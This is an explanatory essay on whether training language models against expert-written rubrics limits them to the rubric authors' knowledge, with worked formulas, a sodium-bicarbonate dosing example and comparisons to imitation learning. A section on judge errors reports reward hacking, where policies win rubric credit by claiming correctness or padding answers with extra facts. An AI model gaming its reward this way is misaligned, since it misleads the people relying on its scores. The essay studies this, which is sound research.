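# Whether training on expert rubrics caps a model at the rubric authors' own knowledge

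## How expert rubrics become a training reward, and what a cap would mean

AI developers borrowed rubrics from teachers, who have long graded essays against a written list of expectations. A rubric for a language model is a list of weighted criteria, written for one prompt, that a person or another model uses to score an answer. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement and define a rubric as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs".

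Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts toward whatever scored well. In mathematics and programming, software can compute the score by comparing a final number or running the code. Nobody has such a program for medical advice, a business plan or a literature review, so experts write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A language model checks each answer against the rubric, and the total score serves as the reward. This raises the question of whether a model trained only against the rubric can become better than the experts who wrote it.

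### From a checklist to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. Its medical training set, RaR-Medicine, has about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Each criterion is a checkable statement with a weight. For each prompt, the model in training (the policy) generates 16 answers, and a second model (the judge) checks whether each answer meets each criterion. The judge's verdicts on an answer are then combined into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. The paper also tries a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

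The tidiest version of the sum comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026):

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. The clip turns a negative total into zero.

One RaR-Medicine prompt concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. His pH is 7.05 and his bicarbonate is 5 mEq/L. The prompt gives a base deficit of −40 mEq/L, which measures how much base his blood lacks. The task is to say how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. Suppose the policy replies: "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, then repeat the blood gas." The real rubric has seven criteria. Five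 of them, slightly shortened, are enough to show how the scoring works.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | met | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid complications | 4 | not met | 0 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780 mEq | 3 | met | 3 |
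| Does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met | −1 |

The points come to 12, the positive weights to 17, and the reward to 12/17, or about 0.71.

The last row is easy to misread because "met" there means the answer has the fault. The judge prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), a large set of automatically generated rubrics, includes several examples to explain this. The denominator leaves out negative weights because, with the −1 included, a faultless answer would score 17/16. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the sum of all weights, but in their training runs they word the faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so the problem does not arise.

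The training algorithm then uses the reward to update the policy. This is usually GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It takes all the answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three other answers to the acidosis question score 1.00, 0.41 and 0. The average of all four is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so the answer above gets an advantage of (0.71 − 0.53)/0.37, or about +0.5. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Some runs add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the answers the base model (the policy before rubric training) would have given.

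Training uses only how the answers in a group score relative to each other. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all 16 miss, adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison also leaves out any merit that no criterion mentions.

### Whose knowledge is in the rubric

GPT-4o, not a physician, wrote the criteria in that table, working from a reference answer supplied with the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues use such answers as stand-ins for expert supervision because, they say, human-written rubrics for these fields are scarce and expensive.

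The reference answers may not be written by humans either. One source for RaR-Medicine is medical-o1-reasoning, which appears to be the dataset that Chen, Cai and colleagues built from medical exam questions in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024). They used GPT-4o to turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, reason to an answer, check that answer against the exam key, and write the full response. For prompts produced this way, humans supplied only the question and its answer in the key, and the rest of the rubric reflects a model's judgment of what a good answer contains.

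Other datasets use rubrics written by human experts. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. For the ComplexConstraints training set, described in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), domain experts drafted a reference response and wrote the rubric against it, and a second expert reviewed the result. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write long research reports, describes rubric methods as typically relying on human experts or assuming that reference answers exist.

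The rubric authors' knowledge can be that of a panel of physicians or that of GPT-4o in 2025, and we can infer little about a limit at one from a limit at the other. Who wrote the rubrics also affects what a training run can show. If a strong model writes the rubrics and a 7-billion-parameter policy trains on them, the policy can improve a great deal while remaining far below the stronger model, so its improvement doesn't show whether a cap exists.

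### Three places for a cap

A rubric score cannot exceed 100%, but that does not limit how good the answers can get. Two answers can both score 100% while one is far better, just as two pupils with full marks in spelling may differ greatly as writers. A cap is a level of answer quality, set by what the rubric authors know, that the policy cannot exceed however long it trains on their rubrics. Detecting a cap therefore requires a measure of quality other than the rubric.

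"What the authors know" covers at least three different things, and a cap could sit at any of them.

The most familiar possible cap is the answer the rubric authors would write themselves. Under that cap, the model would do no better than its experts do on a normal working day. People usually associate this limit with behavior cloning, which trains a model to reproduce expert answers. Rubrics offer at least one way past it, because authors can require things that they often forget or cannot do themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the general case in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, before rubric training existed. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If so, people can train agents on tasks they could not perform themselves, whereas demonstrations require someone who already knows roughly the best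 way to do the task. They make an exception for bare yes-or-no questions, which are about as hard to check as to answer unless the answer comes with an explanation.

The criteria that rubric authors write down in advance may also fall well short of what they know. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners set up automatic checks on a model's outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria, and some went back and revised earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift. The sample was small, and the participants were checking outputs for a software product, not writing training rewards. Still, the finding suggests that a rubric finished before anyone has seen the policy's answers will lack things its author would have asked for.

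Rubric projects differ on whether rubric writers should see model responses first. Mehta and colleagues have their writers read several before writing any criteria. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forbid this in *RubricBench*, a benchmark for rubric-based judging, so that the criteria depend only on the instruction. In that project, two annotators draft a rubric separately, and a senior reviewer merges the drafts, keeping only the criteria on which they agree. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes any condition that only one annotator understood, so the merged rubric can hold less than either person knew.

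Finally, rubric authors may recognize quality that they could neither produce nor describe beforehand. A cap set by what they can recognize would be the least restrictive, but Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that even this cap exists. When a human expert judges an action without seeing its consequences, they write, the result is usually an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater underrates. The standard example is Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move no human would have recommended, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. An expert grading that move on sight might well have marked it down. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward came from winning games. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from the environment, such as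 exam results or a patient's resting heart rate.

In their argument, a human looks at each action. In rubric training, the rubric authors normally never see the policy's answers, and the judge scores them against the authors' written criteria. Anything the authors would have recognized in an answer but did not write down can affect the reward only through the judge's discretion, and met-or-not-met verdicts leave little room for that. So if there is a cap, the written criteria seem likely to limit the model well before the authors' ability to recognize good answers does.

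### Two readings of the same criteria

On the necessary-condition reading, criteria state what any good answer must do and leave the rest open. Zhang and colleagues define rubrics this way, as "essential conditions that a high-quality response must satisfy", and say they do not mean an exhaustive checklist. In one of their examples, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Many different plans could meet both criteria, and a person can write those criteria without knowing the best tour of the city or even having visited it.

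On the target reading, criteria describe a particular answer and pull the policy toward it. Some instructions to rubric writers ask for criteria of this kind. The guide in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics automatically, calls the rubric "the recipe for the ideal answer" and asks for a criterion for everything in a perfect response, including supporting information that would only be nice to have. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives nearly the same writing tips. The clearest example is the acidosis rubric, which requires a dose of about 150 mEq. That figure comes straight from the reference answer, and a physician with good reasons for another dose would lose five points. This is a conventional criterion, meaning one that describes the rubric authors' usual answer but that a good answer could fail.

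Most real rubrics probably contain both kinds. The labels in RaR-Medicine give a rough idea of the mix. GPT-4o, which wrote the rubrics, marked 31% of the criteria as essential, 34% as important, 22% as optional and 13% as pitfalls to avoid, so by its own labels a good share of the criteria are not strictly necessary. But the labels are weak evidence, because the 150 mEq criterion is marked essential.

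The readings diverge when the policy already knows something that the rubric authors do not. The acidosis prompt provides an example, because the patient's numbers are inconsistent. By the usual blood-gas formulas, a pH of 7.05 with a bicarbonate of 5 mEq/L implies a base deficit of about 25 mEq/L, not 40. The full correction would then be a little under 500 mEq instead of 780. Neither the reference answer nor the rubric accounts for this inconsistency.

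A policy that can spot the error might calculate with 25, explain why the first dose should be partial, warn about overcorrection and recommend 150 mEq. That answer misses only the criterion that requires 780, so it scores 14/17, or 0.82. An otherwise identical answer that repeats the faulty calculation scores 1.00. If both appear in the same group, GRPO favors the faulty one. But the policy could also show the calculation that the rubric requires, then add that the stated base deficit looks wrong and needs rechecking. A judge that follows the criteria literally should give that answer 1.00 as well, so adding the correction would neither lower nor raise the score.

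The necessary-condition reading predicts that answers of this last kind are the normal case. The policy learns to meet the rubric authors' conditions reliably and keeps its knowledge beyond them, so it can end up better than the authors, although the rubric neither teaches that extra knowledge nor encourages its use. The target reading predicts that the policy stops using the extra knowledge wherever it conflicts with a criterion, and perhaps also where it takes up space that creditable material could fill. The policy's answers then drift toward those the authors would have given, and they can end up worse than the base model's on points where the policy's original knowledge was better than the authors'. If the policy has no knowledge beyond the authors' own, both readings predict the same steady improvement, so a rising score cannot show which is correct.

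## Working out what the reward leaves open and what it rules out

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact theoretical solution, which shows what a perfectly executed training run would do to answers better than the rubric authors' own. The run would keep those that meet every criterion and drive out those that fail any. Real runs depart from this solution in several ways, most of which disadvantage unusual answers.

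### The trained policy as a reweighted base model

Take a single prompt. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the base model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the policy's probability of giving it, and $R(y)$ for its rubric score. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the policy's average score. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the base model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from the base model to raise its average score.

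Since $R=\beta\log e^{R/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

Dividing the denominator by its total over all answers, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution, $\pi^*$. The objective then equals $\beta\log Z$, which no choice of policy can change, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible policy is

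$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The result is older than rubric training. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave an early analysis of this objective for language models. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for rubric rewards.

The useful part appears when one compares two answers, because $Z$ cancels:

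$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\times e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the two answers have the same score, the last factor is 1, so the odds between them are the same in the trained policy as in the base model, for any value of $\beta$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point this out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

Training can make all the answers with a given score, such as 0.8, more or less common as a group, but it leaves their proportions within the group as they were in the base model. So the rubric neither adds nor removes knowledge within a score level. An answer that the base model would never give stays at zero probability, however good it is.

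### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the base model gives four kinds of answer to a prompt and that someone could measure their true quality. The shares below follow from the formula.

| Answer | Base share | Rubric score | True quality | Share at β = 0.25 | Share as β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: incomplete | 60% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20.6% | 0% |
| B: the authors' conventional answer | 25% | 1 | 0.7 | 63.3% | 83.3% |
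| C: better than the authors', meets every criterion | 5% | 1 | 0.9 | 12.7% | 16.7% |
| D: better than the authors', fails a criterion | 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.4% | 0% |

At $\beta=0.25$, a score of 1 multiplies an answer's base share by $e^4$, or 54.6, and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by $e^2$, or 7.39. The products are 4.43 for A, 13.65 for B, 2.73 for C and 0.74 for D. Dividing each product by their total, 21.55, gives the shares in the table.

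Mean quality rises from 0.55 in the base model to 0.67. Nearly all of the gain comes from turning incomplete answers into conventional ones. The share of answers better than the authors' own rises only from 15% to 16%, because D's loss nearly cancels C's gain. As $\beta$ shrinks, mean quality keeps rising toward 0.73, and it passes the authors' 0.7 when $\beta$ falls below about 0.18.

The average answer can therefore end up better than the one the rubric authors would write, even though they graded everything and never knew what made C better. C gets the same full marks as B, so both become more likely and the odds between them stay at 5 to 1. Training doesn't penalize C for being unusual or give it extra reward for being better. D is just as good as C, but training treats it exactly as it treats the incomplete answer. The base model could give D, but the trained policy almost never does.

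The policy's gain therefore depends heavily on how the better answers split between C and D. If the rubric authors delete the criterion that D fails, so that D scores 1 and nothing else changes, the better-than-author share at $\beta=0.25$ rises from 15% to 31% and mean quality reaches 0.71. If they instead add a conventional criterion that lowers C's score to 0.5 as well, the share falls to 6% and mean quality reaches only 0.64. Under that rubric, mean quality can never pass 0.7, even with $\beta$ close to zero. The base model is the same in all these cases, so whether the policy is capped at the authors' own level depends on one criterion.

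Pairs like B and C occur in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues present two answers to a question about a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Both diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric, but only one urges an immediate CT or MRI scan. Under the formula, training on that rubric would not change the model's preference between the two answers. The example shows that a rubric can give the same score to answers of different merit, but it doesn't show a model outdoing human experts, because GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both answers.

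### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

The example gives a way to test the ceiling that Silver and Sutton attribute to "prejudgement", their word for rating an action before its consequences are known. An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is reporting a consequence. Rubrics are a strong form of prejudgement because their authors decide what counts as good before the answer exists.

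Silver and Sutton say that a ceiling "usually" results, because an agent cannot discover strategies the rater underrates. This is right for D, which the rubric authors undervalue and no amount of training will bring back. The claim fails for C, which is better than anything they would write. C more than doubles its share and lifts the average above the rubric authors' level. The word "usually" allows for exceptions, so C doesn't contradict Silver and Sutton outright. But C is hardly a rare exception, because every better answer is like C wherever the criteria really are necessary conditions.

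A defender of the claim could correctly reply that the authors underappreciate C too, since they give it the same score as an answer worth 0.7. As a result, training on this rubric can never make C more common relative to B. The limit is the average quality of the base model's own full-mark answers, 0.73 here, rather than the authors' level. In a real project, one could estimate this limit before training by sampling the base model many times, keeping the answers with full marks and having experts rate them without using the rubric.

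In the ideal solution, the policy does not "discover" anything, because the base model could already give C. If the base model never gave C, training on this rubric would move the policy toward B and a quality of 0.7, as Silver and Sutton would predict.

The example understates what rubrics can do in one respect, because it gives the authors' usual answer full marks. Authors can ask for more than they normally deliver. Suppose B omits something the rubric requires and scores 0.9, while C scores 1. Then as $\beta$ goes to zero, the probability of C goes to 1 and mean quality reaches 0.9. The authors don't need to be able to write C for this to happen, as long as they have written down a condition that C meets and their own answer misses.

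Silver and Sutton's history of physics shows how much the kind of criterion matters. They suggest that an agent trained on human thinking and expert answers from 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newtonian terms. Suppose experts of that period had written a rubric for explaining Mercury's orbit. If a criterion required deriving the orbit from Newton's law of gravitation, an answer based on general relativity would fail. The same answer could pass a criterion that required reproducing the planet's recorded positions, and an astronomer could write that criterion without any idea that relativity was possible. This second criterion works partly because it relies on observation, as Silver and Sutton want rewards to do. Many rubric topics have no such records, so their criteria have to rely on the rubric writers' opinion.

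### How an exact tie comes apart

The good news about C holds only for an exact tie, because when $\beta$ is small, even a slight difference in score can greatly change the odds between two answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient at 0.01, as do Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds by about 150 for a score difference of 0.05. In the acidosis example, the answer that corrected the wrong base deficit lost 3 points out of 17, so the ideal policy would shift the odds toward the faulty answer by a factor of about 46 million. No real run gets that far. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that developers rarely train models to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly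 close to where it started. But anything that slightly lowers C's average score still turns it into a mild case of D.

GRPO doesn't optimize quite this objective either. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the balance between score and penalty. As the policy concentrates on one answer, the deviation shrinks and the KL penalty counts for less. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may in effect measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which leads to a different formula. In the example, at $\beta=0.25$, that formula gives B about 59% and C about 12%. These percentages are slightly different, but the odds of B to C are still 5 to 1 because answers with equal scores keep their base odds under both formulas.

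**Without a KL penalty**, this protection disappears. Any mixture of B and C earns a perfect average score, so the objective has no preference among mixtures, and the path of training decides where the policy ends up. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that path for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer. If $p_i$ is the current share of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average, then

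$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

The base model's average score in the example is 0.65, so B and C both start with an advantage of 0.35. But B's push is 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 and C's is 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175, so the more common answer gains on the rarer one even though their rewards are equal.

If we follow this equation until the average score reaches 0.88, the same average as the KL-penalized policy at $\beta=0.25$, B has about 71% and C has about 5%, compared with 12.7% for C under the penalty. The odds of B over C have risen from 5 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and they keep rising. Two runs can therefore have the same average rubric score even though one has lost most of the better answers.

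Sinha and colleagues also say that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. That seems too pessimistic when answers earn exactly the same reward, because the penalized objective has a single optimum, which preserves the base model's odds between those answers for any $\beta$ above zero. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that GRPO covered both regions at every nonzero penalty they tried. When they move beyond the toy problem, however, the penalty has to work through limited samples and a neural network.

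**Sampling** makes rare answers easy to lose. If C has a 5% share, 44% of groups of 16 answers will contain no C. Rezaei and colleagues go through their data three times with 16 answers per prompt, so the policy gives 48 answers to each prompt. An answer that the base model gives once in a thousand tries would never appear for 95% of prompts, so training could not reinforce it there even if it deserved full marks. Luck also decides which of two equally good answers appears more often in a group, and the update then favors that answer. With a weak penalty, little pulls the policy back afterwards.

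**Shared parameters** mean that no answer moves alone. The formula treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable, but a language model has one set of weights for everything it writes. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe the effect with a simple approximation. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. An update on answer $j$, with learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A_j$, changes the log-probability of answer $i$ by about

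$$\eta\,A_j\,U_i^{\top}U_j$$

If the gradients for two answers point the same way, rewarding one also makes the other more likely. On a set of mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that correct solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods, which had weak or negative effects on each other.

Rubric training could make C more or less likely through its effects on other answers. Rewarding B may also promote C if the two are written along the same lines. If C takes a different approach, the many updates on B may fail to raise its probability or may lower it. Penalizing D may also make C less likely. In the acidosis case, the answer that replaces the wrong base deficit and the one that only questions it both depend on the habit of checking the figures in the prompt. Training that penalizes the first answer could weaken that habit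 and so make the second rarer. Nobody seems to have measured this for rubrics. Training on thousands of careful rubrics might instead make the policy more careful in general, and C could then become more common than the formula allows.

Huang and colleagues also saw mathematics runs collapse late in training despite a KL penalty. They prove that a fixed penalty can't stop the policy from concentrating on one strategy when that strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to $\beta$. The theorem assumes a gap between the best strategy and the next best, so it applies to B against D but not to an exact tie between B and C.

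### Errors by the judge and rewards for length

So far we have assumed that the judge reads every criterion correctly. Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges' ratings of individual criteria with human ratings, using answers to 500 prompts from each of two datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.811 on general rubrics and 0.768 on expert ones, so they were less reliable where a cap matters most.

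Random errors that affect all answers equally would mostly slow training. Errors that depend on the kind of answer are worse, because they break ties. A judge might easily miss a criterion that C meets in unfamiliar terms, while recognizing the same content in B's standard phrasing. If this lowers C's average reward by 0.05, the ideal odds in favor of B rise from 5 to 1 to about 6 to 1 at $\beta=0.25$, and to about 740 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

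Judges can also be too generous. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a judge sometimes gave answers high scores merely for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. For regrading, the judge had to quote the text that met each content criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that plants known biases in the judge to study how they lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The formula handles an empty claim of correctness badly, because such an answer scores at least as well as C despite its low quality, and grows for the same reason C does.

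Even with a perfect judge, a weighted sum can give the same score to answers of different quality. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide, with 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the resulting calcium carbonate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks because the sum awards points for meeting the criteria and doesn't penalize irrelevant additions unless someone has written a criterion against them.

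This indifference favors longer answers, because the policy answers without access to the rubric. Each additional fact might meet a criterion, and it loses no reward if it doesn't. Suppose an extra sentence has a one-in-ten chance of meeting a criterion worth a tenth of the total. It then adds 0.01 to the expected score, which at $\beta=0.01$ is enough to multiply the odds of the longer answer by $e$, or about 2.7. Ten such sentences multiply them by about 22,000. Training therefore disfavors an answer that is better because it is short and commits to one recommendation, even if it meets every criterion that a good answer needs to meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

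Once a policy has learned a rubric well, its updates may depend on other terms in the reward. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups. The rubric gave no training signal in those groups, so any other term in the reward, such as a length penalty, determined which answers the update favored.

### What the bound on unwritten criteria proves

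Rezaei and colleagues offer a mathematical statement about what a rubric leaves out. They suppose that there is a complete list of true criteria, of which the rubric contains some and misses the rest. Let $f_E(y)$ record with ones and zeros which of the written criteria answer $y$ meets, and let $f_I(y)$ do the same for the unwritten ones. With weights $w_E$ and $w_I$, the true reward and the rubric reward are

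$$U(y)=w_E^{\top}f_E(y)+w_I^{\top}f_I(y),\qquad R(y)=w_E^{\top}f_E(y)$$

Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the policy's parameters $\theta$ raises the average reward fastest. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the rubric's gradient $g_R$ can be from the true one $g_U$:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert_2\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\rVert^2}\;\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

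The last factor is the total absolute weight of the unwritten criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to its parameters. The two rewards differ only in the unwritten criteria, and each criterion is either met or not, so the rewards for any answer differ by at most that total weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the product on the right. The published proof has two equals signs that should be "less than or equal to", but the result still holds.

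Suppose a complete acidosis rubric would include another criterion, worth 4 points, for noticing that the base deficit is inconsistent. The existing rubric then has an unwritten weight of 4, and adding the criterion would bring the bound to zero. B and C are an example of this, since they differ in a way that the true reward would count but the rubric does not.

The proposition assumes that every written criterion is true and correctly weighted, so it does not account for D. The acidosis rubric requires showing 780 mEq, and the proposition would count that requirement as part of the true reward. If a rubric omits nothing but includes one wrong criterion, the bound is zero, yet training on the rubric still teaches the policy to repeat the error.

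A large unwritten weight also doesn't prove that training is going badly. If every answer in a group meets an unwritten criterion, leaving it out adds no error, because it wouldn't have changed how the answers compare. The bound also applies only to a single step, so it doesn't show whether errors cancel or accumulate over thousands of steps. Rezaei and colleagues present their method, which adds criteria during training, as a way to tighten the bound, not to recover the complete list.

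The bound does not account for what the rubric authors know, which is its main gap on the question of a cap. The unwritten criteria may be ones the authors know but forgot to include, or ones nobody has yet worked out. Both kinds count equally toward $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$, but asking the authors for a longer rubric can recover only the first kind.

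## Comparing rubric training with imitation of expert answers

The idea of a cap comes most naturally from behavior cloning, where a simple proof relates the model's performance to that of its experts. The proof has known exceptions, and only part of it applies to rubrics. When researchers compare training on expert answers with training on rubrics, using the same model, the rubric-trained version usually scores higher. But they also use rubrics to measure the results, so the size of the gap is weaker evidence about a cap than it seems.

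### Why a perfect clone equals its expert

For one prompt, write $f(y)$ for the probability that the expert gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model does. Behavior cloning minimizes the cross-entropy between them:

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_y f(y)\log\pi(y)=H(f)+\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy $H(f)$ measures how much the expert's answers vary, and training cannot change it. A perfect clone has a KL divergence of zero, so it gives every answer, including the mistaken ones, as often as the expert does. Its average quality therefore equals the expert's.

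This objective does not measure answer quality. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, suppose the experts always write B, the conventional answer worth 0.7. A perfect clone also writes B every time. The base model gave C, a better answer, 5% of the time, but the clone never does, because any probability left on C raises the loss. Rubric training in the same example kept C and could reach an average of 0.73. The gap is small, but it comes from an important difference between the methods. Cloning teaches the model to leave out whatever the experts' answers leave out, whereas a rubric neither rewards nor penalizes what it leaves out.

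In practice, clones usually perform worse than their experts. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and small errors add up. If a clone makes an average of one mistake per thousand tokens that its expert would not make, only about 61% of its 500-token answers are free of such mistakes. After a mistake, the clone has to continue from text that no expert would have written, and the training data has few examples of how to recover. Cross-entropy also does not weight tokens by importance, so the figure in "150 mEq" counts no more than a choice between two synonyms.

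In *OPD Before RL*, small models trained to imitate a larger teacher that had the rubric in its prompt leveled off well below the teacher on three rubric-scored benchmarks. This happened even when the students wrote their own answers and the teacher corrected them token by token, so the gap did not come only from training on text unlike their own. Imitation may be unable to make up for the students' smaller size or for their never seeing the rubric.

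### How a clone can beat the people it copies

With several experts, the same proof gives a slightly different limit. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model that learns from a group of experts, each equally likely to have answered any given prompt. A perfect clone of the group gives the average of their answer distributions, so its quality is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best expert.

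The limit disappears if the clone picks its most likely output instead of sampling from the distribution it learned. A model does this almost every time when its temperature, the setting that controls how strongly it favors likely outputs, is near zero. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly among ten worse moves, at 6% each. A clone that samples normally finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays that move almost every time, because players choose it more often than any other single move.

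To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on records of online games, limiting each model's data to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never received the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass its players. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes scattered errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes scattered errors. Moves in the 1500 dataset were in fact less varied.

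If 60% of the players in the example had fallen into the same trap, a low temperature would have made the clone fall into it every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this voting effect denoising and adds two more ways a model can outperform its sources. The researchers trained language models on texts that simulated experts wrote about a network of fictional facts.

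- **Denoising** works when experts make different mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
- **Selection** works when experts write mostly about what they know. Even with experts who each knew 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy once there were enough of them.
- **Generalization** means combining facts that no single expert knew together. This was harder. The model answered 34% of such questions, against 20% for a guessing shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

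Selection escapes the earlier limit because the experts are no longer equally likely to have answered each prompt. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be the quality of $a$'s answers to prompt $x$ and $g_a(x)$ the share of the training answers to $x$ that come from $a$. A clone that samples normally can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

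In words, whoever is better on a topic must tend to write more about it.

### What carries over to rubrics

Writing a rubric can filter out an expert's occasional omissions. Suppose a physician remembers each of ten important points 90% of the time. Only about 35% of the physician's answers will contain all ten. A carefully written rubric can list all ten, and a model trained on it can learn to cover them every time, which would make it better than the physician usually is. A model trained to imitate the physician's answers could get much the same benefit when sampled at low temperature, if the physician left out different points in different answers.

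Voting among several rubric authors is riskier because keeping only the criteria they agree on, as RubricBench does, removes valid criteria that only one author thought of, along with individual authors' mistakes.

Selection applies more directly to rubric training. If cardiologists write the rubrics for heart questions and dermatologists write those for skin questions, the model could outperform any one of them across both fields, even if it beats neither group in its own specialty. Anyone who claims that a model has surpassed its rubric authors should therefore say whether the comparison is with each author in that author's own field.

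Generalization might also carry over to rubric training. One author's rubrics could teach a policy to check the figures in a prompt, and another's could teach it to choose a dose. The policy could then do both on a case that neither author could handle. The results with simulated experts suggest that generalization will be the least reliable of the three, and that it will work better when the policy reasons in writing before it answers.

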